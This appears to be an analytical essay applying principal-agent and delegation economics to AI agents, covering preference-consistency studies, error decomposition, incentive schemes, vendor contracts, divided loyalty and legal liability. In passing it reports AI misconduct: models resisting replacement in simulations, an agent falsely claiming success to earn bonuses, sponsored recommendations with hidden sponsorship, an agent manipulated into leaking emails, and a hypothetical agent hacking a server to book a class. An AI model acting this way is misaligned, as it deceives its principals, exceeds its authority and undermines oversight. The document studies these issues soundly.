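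Because markups rose, part of the measured improvement could be money that customers used to keep. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at 10 each and spends 600 on materials, so its value added is 400. If it raises its price by 4% and keeps all its customers, value added rises by 10%, to 440, even though the firm makes exactly what it made before. A private shareholder might not mind, but a government that owns a firm partly to provide cheap goods and decent housing has lost something it wanted.

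In terms of the earlier models, the managers knew more than the ministry and leaned towards commercial results. In an early draft, Kala attributes the gains in performance to managers' concern for their careers. Another draft, *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, reports that managers of firms with more latitude were more likely to join the board of a private company later. A private company looking for directors presumably cares more about growth and margins than about staff flats. The same ambition could therefore explain both the gains and the neglect of what the government valued.

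The programme was also a case of bounded delegation. According to Kala's supplement, it had three levels of latitude. The lower two put a ceiling on the capital a firm could spend on each project, while the highest, which only nine firms reached, had no ceiling. A ceiling on each project can stop a manager from building one enormous plant, but it doesn't by itself limit total spending. With a ceiling of 100, a manager could still spend 950 on ten projects of 95 each. The ceiling also doesn't protect employee housing or keep prices down. One ceiling was enough for the weekly order because the agent could diverge only in the number of units, but a manager of a whole company can diverge in many ways, and the owner needs a limit or a measurement for each one that matters to her.

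Firms had to be profitable to get this latitude, and profitable firms might have kept growing under the old rules, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment in Pakistan. The finding on housing and markups is harder to explain this way, though a firm that was already becoming more commercial might have shown the same pattern.

Researchers see such side effects only if they measure them. If Bandiera and colleagues had recorded only prices, they couldn't have ruled out that officers saved 9% by buying worse goods.

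### Do principals let go when they should?

Field studies can show what happens after a principal delegates a decision, but they seldom show whether she was right to delegate or refuse, because researchers don't know what she knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can tell when keeping a decision loses the principal money.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening used a game much like the one Aghion and Tirole analysed. A principal decides whether to keep the final say or give it to a subordinate, and both then choose how much effort to make. Principals often kept authority even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Those in control made more effort than would have earned them the most, and many subordinates made less.

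Keeping control hurts results more than the theory suggests, because some subordinates stop trying when they have no authority. In the earlier example of choosing a supplier, keeping the decision was worth 72.5 to the owner and giving it to the agent was worth 80. The 72.5 depends on an agent without authority still investigating, with a 50% chance of success. In a lecture on an earlier draft, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of subordinates without authority made no effort, although they would have earned more by trying. If the owner's agent did the same, keeping the decision would be worth only 50 to her.

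Fehr also reported that people with stronger loss aversion, who weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, held on to authority more. Perhaps handing over a decision feels to them like losing something they own. But a principal might also refuse to delegate because she dislikes risk or expects the subordinate to be lazy, rather than because she values authority for its own sake.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to separate these motives. Each principal first stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing over the decision. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. The experimenters then turned each alternative into a lottery with the same prizes and chances but no decision attached, and measured how much cash each lottery was worth to her.

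If she cares only about money, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. If the one that matches handing over is worth more, the difference is the extra payment she demanded for giving up the decision. Her attitude to risk affects both valuations, and her opinion of the agent no longer matters because the chances are now fixed. The difference was positive for a large majority of subjects, and on average the lottery that matched handing over was worth about 17% more.

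A premium of 17% is enough to change the owner's choice of who picks the supplier. Keeping the decision is worth 72.5, so she would want at least 84.8 to give it up. Handing it over is worth only 80, so she refuses and misses out on 7.5, about 9% of what she could have had. If handing it over were worth 100, she would accept despite her preference for control. The preference therefore causes mistakes when the two options are fairly close in value, which means smaller losses.

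Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar figure with a different method in *The Control Premium*. Their participants could bet on their own performance or on a partner's, and on average they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. Subjects in experiments like these play for small sums, so the percentages may not apply to a chief executive deciding who approves a factory. People who seek such jobs may also like control more than the average person does.

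*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compared three reasons people in France and Japan might value control: a desire for power, for independence from others, or for self-reliance. Subjects in both countries were willing to pay for control, but only self-reliance explained a significant part of its value to them. This is somewhat at odds with Dessein and Holden's suggestion that managers keep decisions because they enjoy power. An owner who mainly wants to rely on herself may keep control of the weekly order even if it gives her no sense of power over anyone.

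The preference for control also depends on who is deciding. Teams that reach decisions smoothly value control much less than individuals do, and often show no measurable preference for it, while teams that quarrel value it very highly. A board that works well together might therefore delegate more sensibly than a founder who decides alone.

People do not always want to keep decisions, however. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let subjects choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to someone else. When the division was unfair, those who lost out mainly punished whoever had made the choice, so subjects who delegated it were largely protected. A principal may keep the decisions she enjoys and hand down the ones that will make her unpopular, regardless of what her subordinates know about them.

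## Do AI agents have stable interests?

Delegation theory relies on agents having stable interests. The managers of India's state-owned firms, for example, seem to have wanted better careers, and presumably they still wanted them a month later. The owner can set a ceiling of 100 minus the agent's lean only if that lean stays about the same from week to week, and she can predict how the agent will respond only if it is trying to get something. An AI agent may not want anything in this sense, and what it appears to want may depend on how she asks.

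To fit the theory, an AI agent's aims would have to stay the same when the owner rewords a question, throughout a task of many steps, and after the developer's next update. Most research so far concerns rewording.

### The same question in different words

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a set of scores, one per outcome, that would predict the choices. Each score has an average and a spread, so the method allows for some inconsistency. If two outcomes have similar averages, the model should choose each about half the time.

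The larger the model, the better a single set of scores predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The scores also predicted, to some extent, how the models answered when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

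That last result depends heavily on the form of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", it chose that point for every pair. They also gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

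The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny valuing some lives more than others when asked directly. Training could have taught it to sound impartial without removing the preference that appears when it has to choose. For a principal, the most relevant question format is the one that matches the decisions the agent will make, and a purchasing agent that has to pick one of two suppliers can't answer "no preference".

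Real choices also come up in the middle of larger tasks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected 1.2 million choices from five models, asking each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten to one could become about 25 to one, or four to one. When the models ranked countries, the smallest model's rankings changed least with context and Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed most, so greater ability doesn't seem to bring this kind of stability. Part of the change may be good writing, since a Reddit post is supposed to differ from a news article.

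In all these tests, the model's choices have no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks, such as a shorter and a longer version of the same job or two questions to answer, and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' findings. The models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

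Several of the 20 models also strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically before reporting preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined the same weakness in 30 models that chose between a sooner and a later reward. At horizons of one to five years, several model families gave the same answer less than half the time when the researchers swapped the two options.

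These findings can be reconciled, because averaging thousands of answers in both orders cancels out the effect of order. A researcher can therefore find a coherent ranking even if single answers are unreliable. An owner who asks once about two suppliers gets one answer, which the order may have affected. Even a good ranking may reveal little about behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven recent models. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between the rankings and what the models do.

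### Over a long task

A purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers for a week may take hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether agents fail on such tasks because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

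error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right order is 70 and an agent's orders over 30 runs average 80, with a standard deviation of 20. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 400, so their sum, the total error, is 500. Variance makes up 80% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence".

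The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The erratic share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were more erratic, although they succeeded about as often.

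A fixed lean at every step would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each step of a job adds 2 units of lean and an independent random error of about 5 units. After one step, the random part is 86% of the squared error. After 16 steps, the leans add up to 32 units, while the random errors partly cancel and typically come to 20, so the random part is only 28%. Errors in exam answers and computer code don't add up this neatly, but the results show little sign of a small constant lean that builds up over a job.

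Larger models became less erratic on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. A model can improve even as the erratic share of its error grows. If the erratic part stays at 40 while the rest falls from 60 to 10, the erratic share rises from 40% to 80%, but the total error halves. The models are from 2025, and the main measurements need tasks with a known right answer. These measurements compare the final results of repeated runs, so they don't show whether an agent that starts with one aim gradually adopts another.

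### When the developer replaces the model

When a developer releases a new version of an agent, much of what an owner learned from studying its orders for a year may no longer apply. Few studies measure this directly, but *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers had 13 models act as personal shopping assistants with access to the user's profile and emails. Each assistant recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. The 32 invented users made identical requests but differed in wealth, health and other circumstances. The researchers measured how much the average price of each assistant's recommendations differed between rich and poor users.

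With access to users' whole profiles, GPT-5 recommended flights to rich users that cost $107 more than those it recommended to poor users. With its successor, GPT-5.5, the gap fell to $92 for flights, from $191 to $122 a month for insurance, and from $1,061 to $763 a year for graduate programmes. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the gap for flights fell from $177 to $145. Both newer models still recommended more expensive options to rich users, but the gap shrank by different amounts, such as 14% for GPT's flights and 36% for its insurance. Two pairs of models are far too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that a correction that fits one version, or one kind of purchase, may not fit another.

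An agent's preferences may partly carry over when its owner switches models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, pairs of models ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79. The correlations were weaker for tasks from different occupations, at around 0.5 to 0.6, and models of similar ability tended to agree most. An owner who moves to a much more capable model should therefore expect a bigger change in preferences than one who switches between models of similar ability.

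Developers can also change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. Retraining can also have unintended effects. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then suggested that a user who had trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. A developer who adjusts how an agent writes emails might therefore alter how it orders stock.

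### Divergence without interests

An agent's choices can diverge from what its principal wants even if the agent doesn't want anything itself. The shopping assistants earned no commission, so they gained nothing by recommending a more expensive flight. Priyanshu and colleagues measure only how the recommendations change with what the assistant knows about the user, and don't assume that the assistants have intentions or even a utility function.

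Incomplete instructions explain part of the gap. A user who says only "I have a meeting in Chicago" doesn't specify a price, and an assistant that assumes rich people like comfort may be right. When the user asked for the cheapest option, the gap for flights was $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap in the main comparison, at $198. Most of the gap in these two models seems to have come from what the user hadn't specified.

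Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently. When asked for the cheapest flight, it recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. This clearly went against the request, and the model seldom mentioned the trade-off. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford. Setting a maximum price in dollars, which is less open to interpretation, nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

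A more careful agent would notice when its instructions don't settle what to do. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), current leading models systematically fail to distinguish when a user's stated preferences determine what to do and when they don't. An agent built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as what she wanted.

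Misleading inputs can also produce a divergence. If the stock file counts 10 units twice every week, the purchasing agent will order 10 too few every week. The owner will see a consistent lean toward small orders, but the remedy is to correct the file. The shopping assistants showed a subtler version of this problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, its gap for flights was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox. It opened the two emails about money first in 97% of trials, so it probably gave the user's finances more weight than when it read the other emails too. Giving an agent less information can therefore make its picture of the principal less accurate.

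Other divergences come from habits that the agent learned in training. Hadfield and Koh compare training to writing a contract: a developer can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every event. The agent may therefore learn something slightly different from what the developer intended. Wang and colleagues found a reluctance to give unwelcome answers, which may be such a habit. A purchasing agent with this habit might never mention that last month's order was far too large. A ceiling limits an excessive order whether the agent places it out of habit or on purpose.

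### The case for treating agents as maximisers

Many researchers think economic models of self-interested agents fit AI systems better than these examples suggest. Developers train AI agents to achieve objectives, and Hadfield and Koh conclude that such agents are optimisers, although nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Hadfield and Koh also contrast the findings of Mazeika and colleagues with those of Khan and colleagues, and judge that there is too little evidence to treat AI agents as equivalent to people. An AI agent might even change its own preferences so that its future self serves its present aims better.

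*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI agents have private information, since a supervisor can't see everything an agent has read or how it reasons, and that they can develop goals nobody gave them. As evidence, it cites simulations in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning they were about to be replaced. If both claims are right, a supervisor should expect AI agents to hide information and actions as self-interested people do.

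Commercial pressure may also make agents' preferences more consistent. A purchasing agent that would pay a little to swap supplier A for B, B for C and C for A could keep repeating the cycle, losing money each time. Customers would stop using it, and developers would train the inconsistency out. More capable models have fewer preference cycles, which fits this account but doesn't show that competition is the cause.

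Hägele and colleagues doubt that models become consistent so easily. They argue that only a tiny share of possible systems optimise one fixed goal, so making a model do so takes considerable effort. In a simplified experiment, they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it steadily.

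But the researchers say the training objective was broadly right for the tasks in these experiments. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, systematic errors will make up most of a model's mistakes as models improve and random errors shrink. The two sides therefore disagree less about badly specified goals than about how quickly training will make agents consistent enough to pursue any goal over a long task. The simulations in which models were threatened with replacement don't settle this. They show that a model can act as if it had an aim in a particular situation. That is dangerous enough, but a lean that appears only under threat isn't the constant lean that the delegation models assume.

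The owner needs to know whether her agent's recommendations would change if she started to adjust them, but she doesn't have to decide whether the agent really wants anything.

### Correcting a sincere agent

A sincere agent here is one whose recommendation doesn't depend on what the owner will do with it. It may still be wrong, either by a constant amount or at random. The table shows the owner's loss, measured as the average squared error, with each kind of agent if she follows its recommendation exactly and if she consults it and makes the best use of the answer. The figures are calculated from the invented weekly order, not taken from any study. As before, the right order is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

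| Agent | Followed exactly | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, always wants 10 more | 100 | 308 |
| Sincere, always 10 too high | 100 | 0 |
| Sincere, always 30 too high | 900 | 0 |
| Sincere, random errors with a standard deviation of 30 | 900 | 433 |
| Sincere, 30 too high plus the same random errors | 1,800 | 433 |

The owner can subtract a constant bias but not a random error, because she doesn't know whether this week's error is positive or negative. But a very high recommendation is more likely than not to contain a positive error, so she should move it towards 50, the middle of the range.

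How far she should move it depends on the variance of the right order, which is 833, and the variance of the errors, which is 900. She should give the recommendation a weight of 833/(833 + 900), or 48%, and her own guess of 50 the rest. If the agent recommends 90, she should order about 69. Her average loss is then 833 × 900/(833 + 900), or 433, much less than the 833 she would lose by ignoring the agent or the 900 she would lose by following it exactly.

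Apart from the effort it takes, consulting a sincere agent is never worse for the owner than letting it decide, because she can always follow its recommendation. This reverses the earlier result for strategic agents, which adjust their advice to her.

Adjusting the agent's advice may still not be worth the effort. Suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of only 10. The owner loses 100 if she follows the agent and 89 if she adjusts its advice perfectly, a difference that is hardly worth an hour of her time every week. If a supplier's offer lasts ten minutes, she may not have time to adjust anything. She also has to give the advice the right weight. If she always split the difference between the agent's number and her own guess, she would lose 233 with this agent, more than twice what she would lose by following its advice unchanged. With a sincere agent, the best reasons for handing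 over the decision are therefore that the agent is accurate and the owner is busy, slow or likely to misuse its advice.

Fixed limits need less of the owner's attention than consulting does, because she sets them once and the agent can then order without her. They don't reduce the loss as much, though. If the agent's errors are always 30 units, up or down at random, a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 70 reduce the loss from 900 to 540.

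She can also ask the same question several times and average the answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. With four independent answers, the errors in the owner's example would have a variance of 225 instead of 900, and her loss would fall from 433 to 177. Averaging wouldn't remove a constant bias, and it wouldn't correct for a mistake in the stock file, because every run reads the same file. It also works only before the agent acts, since she can't place four binding orders and keep the average.

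Subtracting an agent's lean works only while the lean stays the same. If an update reduces it from 30 units to 10 and the owner goes on subtracting 30, she will order 20 too few every week and lose 400, whereas she would lose 100 if she followed the new version's advice exactly. Measuring the new lean takes time if the agent also makes random errors. If those errors are typically 30 units, an average over nine weeks would still typically be off by 10.

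The agent may also not stay sincere. If it can read past orders, it could work out that the owner always cuts its number and raise it to compensate. A developer who rewards agents for getting their recommendations accepted might also teach them to ask for more. The owner can check by comparing the agent's recommendations with the orders that later proved right, before and after she starts subtracting 30. If the average excess grows from 30 to 60 and nothing else has changed, she should stop treating the agent as sincere.

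## What replaces pay, career and liability?

People often say that nobody can manage an AI agent like an employee, usually meaning both that it isn't an employee and that it may have no stable interests. A freelance buyer who places the owner's weekly order isn't an employee either. He has no salary or career in her firm, but he wants money and more work, and she can use both to influence him.

A device that works on the freelancer but not on an AI agent depends on the worker having interests, not on employment. Most of the devices that make it safe to give people latitude depend on interests in this way. In the table, "vendor" means the company that sells the AI agent, which may or may not be its developer.

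| Device | With a freelancer | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus pay | A fee that depends on results | Only the vendor can use the money |
| Promotion | No ladder, but larger contracts | Wider latitude after a good record |
| Dismissal | Loss of future work | Replacement, which may deter nothing |
| Reputation | Loss of other clients | A record that buyers can read |
| Professional duty | A licence and a code of conduct in some trades | No licence and no settled standard |
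| Personal liability | Up to what he owns | Somebody else pays |

### How the devices work

Bonus pay makes the agent bear part of the principal's loss. If the owner deducts part of the storage bill from her buyer's fee, the buyer has less reason to order too much, and she can safely give him more latitude.

Pay also motivates people to make an effort, and an AI agent may not need that motivation. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas a developer can in principle design an agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. But somebody has to pay for the agent's computing time, so the vendor may be tempted to limit the agent's effort.

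Promotion rewards good work and also sorts people by what they can handle. Sorting works even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, because an owner who raises the agent's order limit after fifty good orders is acting on evidence.

The threat of dismissal deters a freelancer from cheating because he would lose future work. Suppose he could gain 100 by favouring a friend's firm, and the owner would catch and dismiss him one time in four. If he expects future work from her worth 500, cheating costs him 125 on average, so he stays honest. If he expects only 200, it costs him 50 and he cheats. Damage to his reputation would also lose him work from other clients. The owner can replace an AI agent in minutes, but the threat of replacement affects its behaviour only if it acts as though staying in use mattered to it.

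Reputation also depends on being able to identify the agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies. Without reliable records, an agent might erase or falsify its history. They also ask whether an agent should be permanently blacklisted for one accidental breach of contract.

Professional duty is partly legal. American agency law requires a human agent to be loyal, to disclose what the principal would want to know, to take care, and to obey lawful instructions. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents can't fulfil any of these duties. To judge care, for example, a court asks what a competent member of the profession would have done. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers maintain that standard, whereas benchmarks only rank models. Disclosure includes telling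 the principal what a job will cost. But vendors usually charge by the amount of text processed, and Bai and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that this amount could differ thirtyfold between runs of one model on the same coding task.

Better models may give better estimates and follow instructions more reliably, but people will still have to set up a licensing board and build up a body of malpractice cases.

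Personal liability fails because, as Cheong and colleagues observe, an AI agent has no assets, income or freedom to lose. Hadfield and Koh consider giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. Seizing those assets could compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if the agent cared about keeping them.

### Paying the agent in computing time

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes to restore incentives by rewarding agents with things they can use, such as a stronger model, more computing time or wider permissions. The principal must be able to set the reward and the agent must be able to observe it. The reward must also depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or gain. Promising a bonus in the instructions does not meet all three conditions.

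Su tested the distinction on 60 office tasks whose answers a program could check. In half the runs, Su told the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. In a separately chosen half, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more computing time, and gave every task a check and a second attempt. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed correctly.

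| | Ordinary resources | Extra resources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 90% | 100% |
| Talk of bonus and job | 87% | 100% |

Talk of a bonus made no detectable difference, but extra resources improved results. Su allocated those resources according to the value of the task, not the agent's past performance. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger model with a second attempt does better, not that an agent works harder to earn resources. The result on wording is also weak, because the agents already solved every task in three of the four groups, leaving only 15 scheduling tasks with room for improvement. Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model" and acknowledges the limited room for improvement, as well as the use of only two models and one run per task in each condition.

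The extra resources also cost 4.8 times as much, at assumed prices. By Su's formula, they are worth the extra money only if the cheaper set-up succeeds less than 21% of the time, but it succeeded 60% of the time on the scheduling tasks.

Su also simulated an agent over thousands of tasks. When the agent received a bonus for successes that nobody verified, it claimed success in about 88% of tasks but succeeded in about 55%. The bonuses turned the principal's profit into a loss. The full scheme more than doubled the value produced per unit of resources. Most of that gain came from matching resources to tasks. Removing the rewards for long service changed the result by only 0.1% because, Su explains, the other incentives were already strong enough in this set-up. The simulation can't show whether real agents seek rewards, because Su programmed the simulated agent to seek them.

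If the scheme did work, it would create a new danger. As Su recognises, an agent that values staying in use has a reason to resist being switched off. The owner could again threaten to dismiss the agent, but might be less able to do so.

### Paying the vendor by results

A vendor does have interests, but the usual way of paying it sets them against the owner's. If the owner pays for the amount of text the agent processes, the vendor earns more when the agent overthinks a simple problem. The vendor can also secretly use a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that instead gives the vendor a share of the output's value. The owner sees the quality of the work, but not which model did it or how much computing it used.

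Suppose perfect work is worth 100 to the owner. The vendor can use a cheap model with a maximum quality of 60 or a better one with a maximum quality of 90. More computing brings either model closer to its limit. The cheap model is worth running once the vendor's share exceeds 4%, and the better one once it exceeds 9%. The formulas of Sreenivas and Larson give these results.

| Vendor's share | Model the vendor chooses | Quality | What the owner keeps |
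|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48 | 38 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52 | 36 |
| 42% | Better | 71 | 41 |

Raising the vendor's share from 20% to 30% leaves the owner worse off, because the vendor does only slightly more with the same cheap model. Just below 42%, the vendor switches to the better model and she gains. If she could see which model did the work, she could insist on the better one for a 30% share and keep 44. Not being able to see the model therefore costs her about 3.

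Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to pairs of openly available language models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing the buyer and the vendor settled close to the contract the theory predicts. But those questions have known answers. Similarly, the owner can pay by results for the weekly order because she soon learns how many units the line needed. She can't do so for a decision whose quality she can't judge. A vendor paid on one measure may also neglect what that measure leaves out, as the managers of India's state-owned firms seem to have done.

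A contract of this kind can affect which model and how much computing time the vendor chooses, but it can't change behaviour that the developer has already trained into the model.

### Whom does the agent serve?

Park measured how much of that behaviour a deployer can change. In one of the 20 scenarios, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or stop to find the source. Park first asked each model neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table shows how often this pressure reversed a model's initial preference for the option closer to developers' values, such as stopping production.

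| Model | Share of cases reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before value training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after value training | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

The first figure exaggerates the untrained model's flexibility. The model preferred the cautious option in only half the scenarios, and in those it chose that option 58% of the time on average, so a small push was enough to change its choice. The differences between vendors are more informative. When the welfare of outsiders was at stake, GPT-5-mini gave way in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Neither ever gave way on physical safety or honesty. The choice of vendor therefore also determines which trade-offs a deployer can decide for itself.

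Training can also change whose interests a model puts first, even when the owner never asked for that change. When asked to rank five groups affected by a business decision, the untrained Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, those figures were 28% and 42%.

Cheong and colleagues regard this as a problem of loyalty. A human agent normally serves one principal, and may serve several only if all of them give informed consent. But several parties influence an AI agent's behaviour: the company that trains the model, the one that runs it, the one that builds a product around it, and the user. The user can't give informed consent when she doesn't see the instructions the companies give the agent.

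Some of this divided loyalty is desirable. An agent that refuses to help a firm hide contamination protects the firm's customers, and Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user could be dangerous. The owner has more reason to object when divided loyalty helps the vendor sell. In a study that Cheong and colleagues cite, Wu and colleagues gave 23 models commercial instructions and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The study didn't measure how many deployers give such instructions.

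Outsiders can also get an agent to act for them without offering it anything. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. When an employee is bribed, investigators can look for a motive and a payment, but an agent manipulated this way has neither.

### One record for many copies

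Human buyers at different firms mostly make different mistakes, but a vendor may sell the same agent to thousands of firms, and the copies can all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 firms buy from one supplier, and each firm's order is typically off by 30 units. The total is typically off by 300 if the buyers err independently, because many of the errors cancel, but by 3,000 if the buyers are copies of one agent and all make the same error.

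Hadfield and Koh warn that correlated errors like these could make the economy more fragile. They point to the 2010 "Flash Crash", when about $1 trillion disappeared from markets in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. The case shows how fast software can amplify a shock, but the trading programs weren't copies of a single agent. Copying also has an advantage, since a vendor that finds a shared error can correct it everywhere at once.

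Firms that use copies of the same agent can also pool their records. In the earlier example, an owner whose agent made random errors of about 30 units needed nine weeks to measure its lean to within about 10 units. If 100 such firms share their results and the errors are independent, they can measure the average lean to within about 3 units from one week of orders. A new version makes the old record out of date, but a large group of firms could quickly build a new one.

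The pooled average may still be wrong for her. If each firm's files and instructions shift the lean by about 15 units up or down, the average will typically be about 15 units off for her, even with a million shared orders. She needs some orders of her own to measure her firm's shift. She also needs to know when the version changes, and she may not if the vendor can alter the model without telling her.

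Pooling complicates the finding that public experience favours central control, because the owner can use pooled records to learn about the agent as well as the decision. In the example of the new machine, she learned enough from other firms' experience to choose correctly 80% of the time, so she took the decision away from a manager who was right 70% of the time. If pooled records show that an AI agent chooses correctly 90% of the time, she should leave the decision with it, even after learning from other firms, but if they show 70%, she should take the decision back, as she did with the manager.

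An update to the agent may make what she has learned about it outdated, even though her knowledge of the machine still holds. She therefore has a reason to take familiar decisions back for a while after each new version. The vendor may also hold the fullest record, and experience could then shift control from the firm to the vendor through its default settings. These are inferences from the model, and the surveys behind it covered only human managers.

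### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority?

Suppose the owner has set a ceiling of 75 units and the agent orders 500. If the agent is human, the question under American law is whether he had authority. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* distinguishes several kinds. Actual authority comes from what the owner told the agent or has repeatedly let him do. Apparent authority exists when her conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent may act for her. She can also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits. She may therefore be bound by the order if the supplier had never heard of the ceiling, and if she uses the 500 units she has probably ratified it.

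The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not an agent. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), this makes it harder for a firm to deny responsibility for what its software does. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The order for 500 units is therefore likely to bind the owner. She could try to recover her loss from a human buyer who broke her instructions, but if the buyer was an AI agent, she could try to recover it only from the vendor.

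In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the answer, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him C$812.02, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* notes that the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and binds only the two parties. The case also concerned a wrong answer, not an agent that spent money.

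Perplexity sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told the company to keep its AI products off the site, and a lower court had barred the assistant from Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In August 2026 a more senior court, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order. The assistant worked through the browser on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person" and left Amazon free to bring contract and tort claims, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*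 (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

The decision helped the vendor, but its reasoning also implies that the user is the one who acts. The decision doesn't settle what happens when an agent does something its user never asked for. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes such a case from a discussion paper by a Singapore working group. A woman tells her agent to book a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. The agent's reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up. Liability for negligence depends on who should have foreseen the harm, and the company that built the model had never heard of the server's owner.

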